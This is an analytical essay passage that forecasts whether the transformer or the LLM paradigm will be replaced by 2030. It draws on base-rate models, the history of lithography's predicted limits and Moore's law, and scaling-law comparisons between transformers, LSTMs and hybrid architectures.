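Kenneth Church, who helped bring statistical methods into language research around 1990, saw a slower cycle in the same history. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2007) describes computational linguistics as swinging between empiricism, which learns from data, and rationalism, which builds on logic and explicit rules. Empiricism led in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s. Church suggested, with a question mark, a return to rationalism in the 2010s. The draft is dated May 2007 but cites work from 2008, and the journal version came out in October 2011, so it is unclear how far ahead he was looking.

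Only part of the pattern is based on data. Two independent surveys of the field's main conference provide evidence for the shift to empiricism in the 1990s, but the longer oscillation is a curve that Church drew "to make a point", as he admits in the caption.

Church did offer two reasons for the swing. His generation had deliberately chosen easy problems, the "low hanging fruit" that a program could solve by looking at short runs of words. With most of those problems solved, the next generation would have to deal with links between words far apart in a sentence, which Chomsky had said such methods could not handle. Students also tend to rebel against their teachers, as Church's generation had rebelled against Chomsky.

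The forecast was half right. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) reports that the next generation did rebel, but with neural networks instead of logic, and its revised history lists the 2010s as a third period of empiricism. The timing was good, since the change came about twenty years after the last one. The diagnosis was also good, since attention deals with those links between distant words. The forecast got the direction wrong because its pendulum model allowed for only two directions, and the field took another.

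Church and Liberman call the pendulum metaphor unfortunate, but they expected a future beyond BERT, a transformer from 2018, because paradigms had changed every few decades. Church had made a looser version of this prediction in *The Case for Empiricism (With and Without Statistics)* (2014), where he called it "a good bet" that tomorrow's dominant trend would not be today's. That version can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

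A switch every twenty years means a hazard of 0.05 per year and a 19% chance of a change by the end of 2030. Taken literally, the pendulum implies that the next switch will come in the 2030s, while Hao's list implies the 2020s. The table shows the results of other ways of counting.

| Which changes count | Rate | Chance of a change by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A new technique each decade | 1 in 10 years | 34% |
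| Shifts of method in Hao's word counts, 1993 to 2018 | 2 in 25 years | 28% |
| Hao's list of techniques, extended to 2026 with no further change | 5 in about 70 years | 25% |
| Language architectures since 2012 (recurrent networks to transformers) | 1 in 14.2 years | 25% |
| Church's switches | 1 in 20 years | 19% |
| Hand-written rules to statistical methods to deep learning | 2 in about 70 years | 11% |

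The range from 11% to 34% understates the uncertainty, because each row is calculated as if its rate were known exactly. The rate for language architectures is based on one event. A standard 95% interval for such a rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times it, which would put the chance anywhere from 1% to 80%.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's general form

Gott's rule uses only the incumbent's survival so far, and the constant-hazard model uses only past changes. A forecaster who knows both can combine them, starting with a formula that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow.

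Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, where success here means a change of method. Before any trials, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This works out the same as pretending to have already seen one success and one failure. After *n* years without a change, the chance of one next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of getting through the next *k* years is a product in which most terms cancel:

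(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

The transformer has lasted nine full years, so Laplace's rule gives it a 10/14 chance of surviving the next four and a 29% chance of being replaced. Using months instead of years raises the chance of replacement to 30%. Laplace's estimate approaches Gott's as the trials get shorter, so it is not a third independent estimate either.

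In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) used the rule as a starting point for forecasting AGI. He found that it implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Nobody at the field's founding meeting in 1956 should have believed those odds. The rule is also implausible for forecasting how long a paradigm will last, since it would have given the transformer only an even chance of getting through its first year.

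Davidson's general form has four inputs:

- The start date determines which years count as failures.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.
- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace sets at one half.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast the forecaster lowers that chance as failures accumulate. A higher number means slower updating.

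If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. As *v* grows very large, the failures have almost no effect on the result, and the formula approaches a constant hazard of 1/*N*.

To apply this to the transformer, count 2020 to 2026 as seven failures and 2027 to 2030 as four more trials.

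| First-trial probability | Virtual successes | Chance of replacement by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 13% |

The second and third rows start from the same base rate but give it different weight. Seven years without a replacement cut the yearly chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 17 with one virtual success, but only to about 1 in 11 with five. Davidson preferred between half and one virtual success for AGI, but allowed that slow updating could make sense for someone with many very similar past cases. One could argue for five because Hao's list contains five past changes, or for one because those changes weren't very similar to the replacement of the transformer.

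The framework leaves out any evidence about how close a challenger is. Epoch AI noted in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) that it also depends heavily on judgement, because the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the result.

For version A, which concerns the architecture, most of these calculations fall between 20% and 37%, and 30% is a reasonable starting point before any discount for undisclosed designs. Version B should start lower, at perhaps 20%. Hybrids and text diffusion models still count as LLMs, so B would require a bigger break with current practice than most of the changes on Hao's list, and the slower rates should get more weight.

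### Research effort as the clock

All of this treats 2027 as equivalent to 1977, when far fewer people worked on AI. If new methods come from research, it might make more sense to count the amount of research done than the number of years passed.

Davidson defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. This raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, because AI was growing faster than research fields in general and so had more trials per year. He had based the 4% on those fields and assumed they typically grew 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. For AI, his sources gave growth rates from 3% to 21% a year, and he preferred 11%, which came from a count of peer-reviewed papers over twenty years.

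That adjustment doesn't apply to the 2030 question. The past changes of method happened in AI itself, so the base rate already reflects the field's rapid growth. Under Davidson's definition, a field that keeps growing by 11% a year has the same number of trials every year, so the hazard stays flat however many researchers there are and rises only if growth speeds up.

The record is evidence against a simpler effort-based model, in which every researcher-year has the same chance of producing the next paradigm. At 11.4% annual growth, the exact figure in Davidson's source, the number of papers published each year rises almost ninefold in twenty years. If paradigm changes came at a fixed rate per paper, they should have been almost nine times as frequent at the end of that period as at the start. Yet deep learning has already led for longer than the decade that Hao gives to support vector machines.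 Later discoveries may need more work than earlier ones, as Davidson's percentage definition assumes.

AI assistance could make cumulative research grow faster. Suppose that cumulative research has been growing by 11% a year and that, at this pace, the leading method has changed once a decade. If AI systems doubled the field's yearly research output from today, the cumulative total would grow by about 107% by the end of 2030 instead of 53%. The chance of a change in that time would rise from 34% to 50%. It wouldn't double, partly because each new trial requires a 1% increase in the total, which takes more research as the total grows.

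Estimating research output from AI's share of the work takes several doubtful steps. If AI did a quarter of the work and people did as much as before, output would rise by a third, and the chance of a change would be 40%. If AI did half, output would double. But people may do less once they have help, or spend their time checking what the AI produced. AI's share of code is an even poorer guide, because writing code is only one part of research and some of the code AI writes would never have been worth a person's time. Faster coding also doesn't increase the computing power available for experiments.

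The topic of the extra research also matters. A company with a large investment in transformers can use AI assistance to make them cheaper and better, which would raise the standard a challenger has to meet and prolong the transformer's lead. The effort clock raises the forecast only to the extent that the extra research goes into alternatives, which counts of researchers or papers don't measure.

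## Testing the claim that the current method is reaching its limit

The starting figures of 30% for version A and 20% for version B don't account for how well today's models are doing. Critics of LLMs often argue that the approach is reaching a limit, so something else will have to replace it. If limits were a reliable sign of replacement, a forecaster who believed the critics should go well above the base rate. Chip manufacturing is a good test because engineers there have been announcing numerical limits since the 1970s.

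### The S-curve argument

Richard Foster gave the argument its best-known form in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. A forecaster plots a technology's performance against the effort people have put into improving it. Progress is slow at first because engineers are still learning what works. It then speeds up and slows again near a physical limit, so the curve is S-shaped. One of Foster's examples was the sailing ship, whose sails can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion, however much designers refine the ship. When returns to effort start to fall, a company should expect a different technology to take over.

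Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the curve to phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical. Between 1940 and 1958, scientists at Allied Chemical, Monsanto, Chevron and other companies spent about 100 man-years steadily improving the process for making it from naphthalene. By 1972 they had spent another 70 man-years and gained little. The curve worked in this case, but its horizontal axis is effort, so predicting a date also requires predicting how many people will work on the problem. With twice the staff, the companies could have done the last 70 man-years of work in seven years instead of fourteen.

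A standard formula for an S-curve is

*P* = *L* / (1 + exp(−*b*(*E* − *m*)))

where *P* is performance, *E* is the effort so far, *L* is the limit, *b* sets the steepness and *m* is the effort at which performance reaches half of *L*. While *E* is far below *m*, *P* is very nearly *L* exp(−*bm*) × exp(*bE*). *L* and *m* appear there only in combination, so a high limit a long way off fits the early data as well as a low limit close by. Until progress begins to slow, the limit has to come from somewhere other than the curve, usually from physics.

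Real technologies also improve less smoothly than the formula assumes. One group of researchers compared forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 technology-years of data. A model in which performance jumps and then stays flat predicted better than the traditional curves, though the group had designed that model itself, so the result calls for some caution. If progress does come in jumps, a flat stretch may be a pause before the next jump rather than the technology's limit, and the curve alone won't show which.

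### How the limit of optical lithography moved

Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined a technology whose experts had derived its limit from physics and were still wrong. She collected data on every commercial development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people.

The technology is optical lithography, which chip makers use to print circuits with light. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, called a resist, and project the image of a template, called a mask, onto it. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so the most important property of a lithography machine is the smallest line it can print. A formula known as the Rayleigh criterion gives its resolution:

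resolution = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens. The constant *k* covers several other factors, including the chemistry of the resist. A lower resolution is better because it means finer lines.

Around 1977, experts believed that *k* was about 1 and that the aperture could not go much above 0.167. The machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 0.436 micrometres (µm), which gave lines of about 2.6 µm. The experts thought it would be hard to use wavelengths below 0.24 µm. These assumptions implied a limit of 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 µm. They expected machines using X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to take over by the end of the 1980s.

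The aperture of 0.167 came partly from the users of the machines. A larger lens prints finer lines, but it has a smaller depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / aperture²

Chip makers in the early 1980s needed a depth of focus three times the resolution. With *k* at 1, that means 0.5 × wavelength / aperture² = 3 × wavelength / aperture. The wavelength cancels, so the aperture is 0.5/3, or 0.167. The algebra is correct, but the 3 reflected what factories could cope with at the time.

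As the machines approached their supposed limit, chip makers spent more time managing focus, and the best of them eventually needed a depth of focus only about equal to the resolution. Changing the ratio of depth of focus to resolution from 3 to 1 raises the largest usable aperture to 0.5 and lowers the limit to 0.24/0.5, or 0.48 µm.

That gain would have helped little without comparable improvements in lenses. Until 1980 most machines focused light with mirrors, and mirror systems are very difficult to build with an aperture above 0.167. Machines with refractive lenses, which bend light as it passes through them, appeared in 1978. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, then entered the industry and made a series of breakthroughs in a science that the experts had considered mature.

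Better resists and tighter process control meanwhile lowered *k* to about 0.8 in production and below 0.5 in research. At 0.5, the formula gives 0.24 µm. By the time Henderson wrote, industry experts put the limit at around 0.2 µm, about a seventh of the 1977 figure.

The challengers had to keep up with these improvements. The first X-ray machines aimed at lines of 1 to 1.5 µm, which would have been enough to win in 1980. By 1994 they needed to reach about 0.1 µm, and nobody had found an easy way to make X-ray masks that accurate. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. Established products in older industries had also improved under pressure. Henderson cites work by Utterback and Kim on household iceboxes, which got much better once electric refrigerators arrived, and on gas lighting, whose improvement nearly bankrupted Edison's young electric company.

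She attributes the mistake to long experience with one design, which made its current performance look like a law of nature. She adds that a belief in limits can be self-fulfilling, because companies that expect a technology to become obsolete invest elsewhere. If X-ray machines had taken over when predicted, historians could have cited the Rayleigh criterion and called the outcome inevitable.

### When the replacement finally came

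Henderson's paper contains a similar forecast. She reported that, at the then-current rate of progress, the 0.2 µm limit implied that another technology would replace optical lithography at the leading edge within three to four years, or by 1998 at the latest. *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments* (Henderson, 1997) still described optical lithography as the tool of choice.

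Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, reached nearly the same number in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). He saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 µm. He admitted that some people, himself included, had said the same about one micrometre, but he thought this time was different because finer lines would need wavelengths that almost every material absorbs.

By 2008 the industry had reached 0.037 µm, according to *FAB Expectations*, an article from SPIE, the professional society for optics. Engineers had moved to 193-nanometre light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which allows an aperture above 1. The table shows how each input to the formula changed, with the 2008 aperture calculated from the other figures.

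| Input | Around 1977 | Early 1990s | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* | 1.0 | 0.8 in production, 0.5 in research | 0.25 |
| Wavelength in nanometres | 240 | 240 | 193 |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 0.5 | about 1.3 |
| Smallest line in µm | 1.44 | 0.38 in production, 0.24 in research | 0.037 |

Wavelength contributed least, although the experts of 1977 had considered it the only practical route to finer lines. The aperture rose almost eightfold, and *k* fell to a quarter of its old value.

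The 0.25 limit is firmer than the earlier ones, because *k* cannot go lower in a single exposure. Chip makers got round it by splitting the pattern between masks and exposing the wafer more than once. Flagello reports in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories eventually printed features a twentieth of the wavelength in size, and comments, "Nobody predicted this." By then the main constraint was cost. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* points out that printing a layer in two steps takes twice as long. Manufacturers were already considering three or four steps.

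Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, finally took over at the leading edge. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC (2019) dates its first volume production with EUV to the second quarter of 2019, 21 years after the latest date implied by the 1994 forecast.

People working on EUV, the challenger, had also been too optimistic. According to IEEE Spectrum, the industry once expected EUV by 2004. Jos Benschop, who started the EUV programme at the Dutch machine maker ASML, had predicted 2006. In *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history on ASML's own site, he admits he was 13 years out. The hardest problem to solve was the light source, which vaporizes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second.

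A conditional forecast did better. SPIE's 2008 article called throughput the big question and predicted that EUV would eventually become the mainstream method if its machines could process more than 100 wafers an hour. ASML's light source later reached 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and customers began to invest heavily. The condition gave outsiders a way to track progress that a date alone would not have provided.

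The SPIE article repeats a lithographers' joke that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away. Anyone who forecast every year from 1977 to 2018 that it would end within seven years would have been wrong 35 times and then right seven times. The last seven would have deserved little credit, because the forecaster had no more insight in 2012 than in 1990.

People could also dispute whether the original prediction came true even in 2019. EUV is a form of light, but researchers first called it "soft X-ray" lithography, so they could count it as either X-ray lithography or a continuation of optical lithography. The older machines also stayed in use. Hofman's history describes EUV as taking over the critical layers of a chip, which leaves other layers to other machines. Anyone judging the prediction would have had the same trouble as Frankle and Rush.

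### The predicted ends of Moore's law

Lithography was one part of a larger trend, Moore's law, which people have also declared over many times. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. In 1975, he revised the rate to a doubling every two years.

Moore arrived at the slower rate by breaking the trend into parts. Chips had become bigger, their features had become smaller, and designers had found better ways to use the empty space between components. He attributed roughly half the progress to this better use of space. That contribution had to end because the memory chips Intel was about to sell had no empty space left.

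Moore correctly predicted the slowdown, but it started earlier than he expected. He had allowed five more years of doubling every year because he knew which memory products were coming. Those products lost data at random and never reached the market, and the slower rate began immediately. In 1995, Moore said he would have had more reason to be proud if he had trusted the calculation and ignored his inside knowledge.

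Other limits were just as real. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. According to IEEE Spectrum, the rule broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors became so small that they leaked current even when switched off. Forecasts that extrapolated past progress were then badly wrong. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* quotes Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, predicting in 2002 that processors would run at 30 gigahertz by 2010. An Intel chip reached 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, and nearly ten years later standard processors still ran at less than twice that speed.

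When clock speeds stalled, the industry stayed with silicon chips but put several processing cores on each one, and the number of transistors kept rising. A forecaster in 2002 could have correctly predicted that clock speeds were about to stall and still been wrong to conclude that the chip was finished. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law*, Michael Mayberry of Intel said that a single technology does run into limits, but that Intel had been modifying its technology every five to seven years for 40 years.

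HPCwire's *More Doom and Gloom on Moore's Law…Sort of* (2016) relayed a report in *Nature* that the chip industry's own planners would acknowledge in their next roadmap that Moore's law was nearing its end. That July, Digital News Asia's *Doomsday prediction for transistors* (2016) reported the roadmap's forecast that transistors would stop shrinking in five years, or 2021. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* now lists machines for chip generations called 7, 5, 3 and 2 nanometres. Because these names don't measure physical size, the list shows that manufacturers kept introducing new generations, but not that the number of components on a chip kept doubling on schedule.

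Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which version of it one means. In a 2015 IEEE Spectrum article, the lithographer Chris Mack thought the fall in the cost of a transistor might be about to stop. The cost of making a given area of finished chip had been rising by about 10% a year, while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25%. On those figures, a transistor still got about 17.5% cheaper each year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). For the fall to stop, the cost per area would have had to rise by a third each year, or the shrinking would have had to slow. Mack's warning is useful because both rates can be measured.

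Physical limits are real. In an interview quoted by Physics World, Moore said that the walls he saw ahead "keep receding", but he expected the speed of light and the size of atoms to stop miniaturization eventually. Lithography and Moore's law are famous because they lasted so long, whereas nobody presents the naphthalene case as a surprise. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often claims about limits fail, but they do show that a limit can be correct on its own assumptions and still be useless for predicting when a replacement will arrive.

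### Limits claimed for deep learning

In 2020 Neil Thompson and colleagues argued that deep learning was approaching the limits of affordable computing power. According to MIT CSAIL's *The computational limits of deep learning*, the team examined more than 1,000 research papers on image classification, object detection, machine translation and other tasks, and how much computing each task required. The team expected that either deep learning would move to methods that needed less computing, or machine learning would move to techniques more efficient than deep learning.

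Computing power could run short because reducing a model's error can take far more of it. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. For computing power, error is usually proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the amount used in training. If *a* is 0.1, halving the error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much computing power.

How soon that becomes a barrier depends on what else changes. The rates below are illustrative.

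| What changes each year | Time to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Chips deliver 40% more computing for the same money, and budgets stay flat | 21 years |
| Developers use three times as much computing | 6.3 years |
| Developers use three times as much, and better methods halve the amount needed | 3.9 years |

The argument for a limit has to assume that budgets, hardware and methods stay roughly the same. Thompson's team considered ways around the limit. One is specialized chips, which face diminishing returns according to the MIT summary. The summary also covers methods of compressing a trained network, whose savings were impressive but small compared with the growth in computing, and automated searches for efficient designs, which use a lot of computing themselves.

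Later developments look most like the outcome in which deep learning became more computationally efficient. Mixture-of-experts models such as ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base and hybrids such as Kimi K3 use less computation per token. Developers also spent far more on computing, so the pressure that Thompson's team described was real and remains. But developers responded by changing parts of deep learning. The claim allowed for this response, so it was not really a forecast that deep learning would end, and it could hardly fail because it gave no date.

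The title of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", makes a much bigger claim. For it to be true, deep learning as a whole would have to stall whatever architecture, data or training method developers tried next. The title was wrong as a statement about progress in general, because deep learning was still the dominant method in December 2026 and its best systems could by then do far more than in 2022, notably in programming and mathematics.

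The claim could still be right in a narrower sense. The title doesn't specify a measure of progress, and a system can get much better at programming while continuing to make up facts. Someone who judges systems mainly by their reliability may think the method is reaching its limit while others see rapid progress.

Reports emerged in late 2024 that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had reached a plateau. Such a plateau would limit LLMs as a whole only if reinforcement learning added little afterwards and models used a fixed amount of computing on each answer. Neither condition held. In 2025 and 2026 developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and built models that work through a problem at length before answering. The reports may still have been accurate about pretraining, but outsiders can't easily check because the leading companies don't publish how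 much each stage contributes.

A correct claim about a component can even make the paradigm last longer, if engineers learn from it what to fix. If running attention on long texts becomes too expensive and developers switch to hybrids, version A of the 2030 question becomes more likely, but version B becomes less likely because cheaper LLMs are harder to displace. A plateau in pretraining has no direct effect on version A. It doesn't fulfil version B either, because a model first trained to predict text still counts as an LLM however much training follows.

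A bare claim that the current method is near its limit should therefore move a forecast only slightly. Such claims appear both when a technology is about to be replaced and when it has decades left. Suppose they are 1.2 times as common before a replacement as at other times. The starting 30% for version A corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by 1.2 gives 3.6 to 7, or 34%. The 1.2 is a guess, but raising the forecast from 30% to 60% would require such claims to be 3.5 times as common before a replacement, which is very hard to defend given the history of lithography.

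### A checklist for the next claimed limit

An argument that states its assumptions may deserve a larger adjustment to the forecast. These questions help to decide how large, using the computation that attention requires as the example.

1. **What does the limit assume?** Write it as a formula if possible and list every input. The cost of attention depends on the length of the text, the number of layers that use softmax attention and the price of computing. Only the growth with the square of the length is mathematics. The rest is current practice, like the aperture of 0.167.

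2. **Who is working on each assumption?** Moonshot AI and the developers of Qwen have cut the number of softmax layers, Google has altered its attention layers to handle long texts, and chip makers are working on the price of computing. Look outside the field as well, since some of the lenses that rescued optical lithography came from newcomers to the industry. An assumption that nobody has a reason to attack is more likely to last.

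3. **Could users put up with less?** Chip makers managed with a third of the depth of focus they had once required. Users of language models might likewise accept slightly worse recall of details from far back in a long text if the price fell enough. That would favour layers with a fixed-size memory.

4. **Is a rival ready, and ready for what?** The rival has to beat what the incumbent will be able to do when it arrives, as the X-ray machines failed to. For version A, rivals such as Kimi K3 and NVIDIA's hybrids are already in use. They don't help version B, which needs a rival to LLMs themselves, and that rival would have to outperform the LLMs of 2030, not those of today.

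## Dating a challenger's takeover

Claims that the incumbent is near its limit don't identify what will replace it. Once there is a particular challenger to measure, a forecaster can estimate when it will outperform the incumbent and when it will become dominant. The transformer beat recurrent networks at translation in 2017 but became dominant only in 2019 or 2020, by the dating used earlier for Gott's rule.

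The 2030 question depends only on the second date. A challenger usually has to perform better before it becomes dominant, though a cheap one may spread while it is still slightly worse.

### Where two scaling laws cross

Even a perfect language model would make some errors, because people don't write predictably. The rest of a model's error is its reducible error, which usually follows a scaling law in computing power, *C*:

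reducible error = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

The coefficient *A* sets the level of the curve, and the exponent *a* sets how steeply it falls. A challenger with a larger exponent will eventually overtake the incumbent even if it does worse today, provided both curves keep their shape.

Suppose that, at the largest scale anyone has tested, the challenger's reducible error is *r* times the incumbent's, and its exponent is better by *d*. When computing power grows by a factor *x*, the ratio between the two errors shrinks by a factor *x*^*d*. The curves therefore cross when *x*^*d* = *r*, or

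*x* = *r*^(1/*d*)

If the challenger's error is 5% higher and its exponent is better by 0.01, *x* is 1.05^100, or about 130. A developer's largest run will grow by that factor in about three years if it grows fivefold a year, but the date is very sensitive to the exponent.

| Exponent advantage | Growth in computing power before the curves cross | Years at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 17,000 times | 6 |
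| 0.01 | about 130 times | 3 |
| 0.02 | about 11 times | 1.5 |

These dates assume that both sides have the same budget. Suppose the incumbent's exponent is 0.09 and the challenger's is 0.10, but the challenger's developers can afford only a tenth of the computing power used for the best transformer. The larger budget lowers the transformer's error by a further factor of 10^0.09, or 1.23. The challenger must then close a gap of 29% instead of 5%, which takes 16 years instead of three. A better design from a small company may therefore take a very long time to beat the leading models, unless a large company adopts it.

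### Why small tests can't fix the date

The exponents have to come from experiments, and a challenger's early experiments are usually small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that changing a training run's random seed can shift a model's error by about 0.02, which would be 1% of a reducible error of 2.

Measurement errors of 1% are enough to make the forecast useless. Suppose researchers train both designs at two scales, one with 100 times the computing power of the other, and each of the four measurements is off by 1% in the direction that makes the errors add up. The measured difference in exponents will be wrong by 0.04/ln(100), or about 0.0087, so a true advantage of 0.01 could appear as anything from 0.0013 to 0.0187. With the 5% gap held fixed, the predicted crossing is 23 years away at the low end of that range and less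 than two years away at the high end.

Widening the range of computing power to 10,000-fold would halve the error in the exponent, but few groups developing a challenger can afford that. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) is a serious effort by academic standards, comparing designs at sizes from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, but its largest computing budget is only 20 times its smallest. Measuring at five budgets averages out some of the noise but doesn't fully make up for the narrow range.

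What researchers choose to count can also change the slope of a fitted curve. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. A table in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) shows that their way of counting understates the size of the smallest model listed by 93%, but the largest by only 8%. The error shrinks as models grow, so it changes the slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) traces an important disagreement between two well-known sets of scaling laws to this choice.

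### The switch from LSTMs to transformers

Before the transformer, the leading design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads text in order and carries forward a fixed-size memory. Kaplan and colleagues compared the two in 2020, using the same data and passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later tokens. One would expect this from a fixed-size memory, which has to compress more and more text as the passage goes on.

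Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap grows with scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million on the same web text. With *C* in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, their fitted curves were:

- Transformer: reducible error = 86.2 × *C*^(−0.093)
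- LSTM: reducible error = 39.7 × *C*^(−0.067)

The fitted curves cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the smallest amount of compute in the fit. They are unreliable that far below the data, but the transformer was clearly ahead at every scale that mattered, so a forecaster in 2017 would have had no future crossing to predict.

Small tests would still have understated the transformer's advantage. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a transformer to bring reducible error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the computing budgets of 2017 and estimate a gap of about 77 times. They warn that some designs might look worse than the incumbent in small tests and pull ahead only at a scale few people can afford to try.

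Later improvements to the transformer had much less effect on the exponent. When the team undid four of the main changes made since 2017, including one to how the model encodes word order, the exponent fell from 0.093 to 0.089. This fits Dosi's distinction between a change of paradigm and progress along a trajectory, although the experiments covered only a few changes at small scale.

The 95% confidence intervals on the exponents extend no more than 0.001 either way, but they cover only the scatter of points around the curve. Gundlach and colleagues expected larger errors from model tuning, the choice of data and the estimate of irreducible error. Other studies they cite found transformer exponents from 0.092 to 0.154, a range more than twice as wide as the difference between their own transformer and LSTM exponents. Comparing exponents from different studies is therefore of little use. The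 two designs need to be trained on the same data and tuned with equal care, and few researchers had studied how best to scale an LSTM.

The team's main result was that the methods of 2023 needed 3,360 times less computing power than LSTMs to reach the same performance. They tested how an error in the exponents would affect this figure. Making the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller gave figures from 485 to 35,860, even when they held the curve fixed at a point within the range they had measured.

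A very large exponent advantage would be easy to spot. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a redesigned recommendation system whose training exponent was about three times its predecessor's. If a new kind of language model tripled the transformer's exponent of 0.093, a 5% gap would disappear with 30% more computing power. Forecasts are needed when the exponents are close, but those crossings are also the hardest to date.

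### Error bands for a trend

A date such as "three years from now" needs a range around it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals, to work out how wide such ranges should be. They made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each time fitting a trend to the previous five yearly changes in cost, and compared them with actual costs up to 20 years later.

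In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year sets the technology back permanently instead of being cancelled by a return to the old trend line. If the typical yearly shock is *K* and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, the variance of the error after *τ* years is about

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

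The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it becomes the larger of the two at long range. Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula predicts, because shocks in consecutive years tended to go in the same direction. After Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the model matched the errors well.

Farmer and Lafond then used their formula to estimate when one technology would overtake another. In 2013 solar panels were getting about 10% cheaper a year. They compared solar with a hypothetical rival that was a third of the price and wasn't getting any cheaper. The trend lines cross after 11 years. If the rival's price stays exactly flat, the formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after 11 and only 72% after 17.

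The same reasoning applies to a challenger in AI. In the example with a 5% gap and an exponent advantage of 0.01, the gap closes by about 1.6% a year. Suppose that new training techniques on either side typically move the gap by another 2% a year in either direction, and that the forecaster has data on only three yearly changes. With the variance doubled as above, the challenger has about a 58% chance of being ahead at the end of 2030. A forecaster who relied on the crossing date alone would expect it to have been ahead for a year by then.

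The 2% shock is a guess, and Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than the errors of AI models. They also started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. A new challenger could be like those 13, so its error band should probably be wider than Farmer and Lafond's.

Basing forecasts on how much of a product the industry has made, rather than on time, wouldn't have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods. In the vast majority of cases, their forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

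### How the current challengers perform

*Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang, December 2023) listed a dozen designs, including S4 and Mamba, that people thought were threatening attention's position. None of them has taken over by itself. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a personal blog post, cites a survey that found only transformers among the top ten models on every major benchmark. That survey predates Kimi K3, which is a hybrid.

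Hybrids have done better because attention and recurrence fail at different tasks. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) illustrates this with a piece of code that has a long list of zeros and ones and five variables that each point to a place in the list. Many lines then swap the variables around, and the last line looks up the item that one of them now points to. A recurrent layer can follow the swaps, but its fixed-size memory can't hold the list if it is long enough. An attention layer can look up any item in the list, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow an unlimited number of swaps, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity. A hybrid can do both, and in the paper's small experiments it kept solving the problem at lengths where the transformer and the recurrent network both got worse.

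This advantage depends on the type of recurrent layer. S4 and Mamba are as limited as transformers at following swaps. Merrill and colleagues used a modified DeltaNet layer that can exchange two stored values. They note that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, an earlier hybrid from Moonshot AI, lack this modification. Their proof therefore doesn't explain why those commercial hybrids work well.

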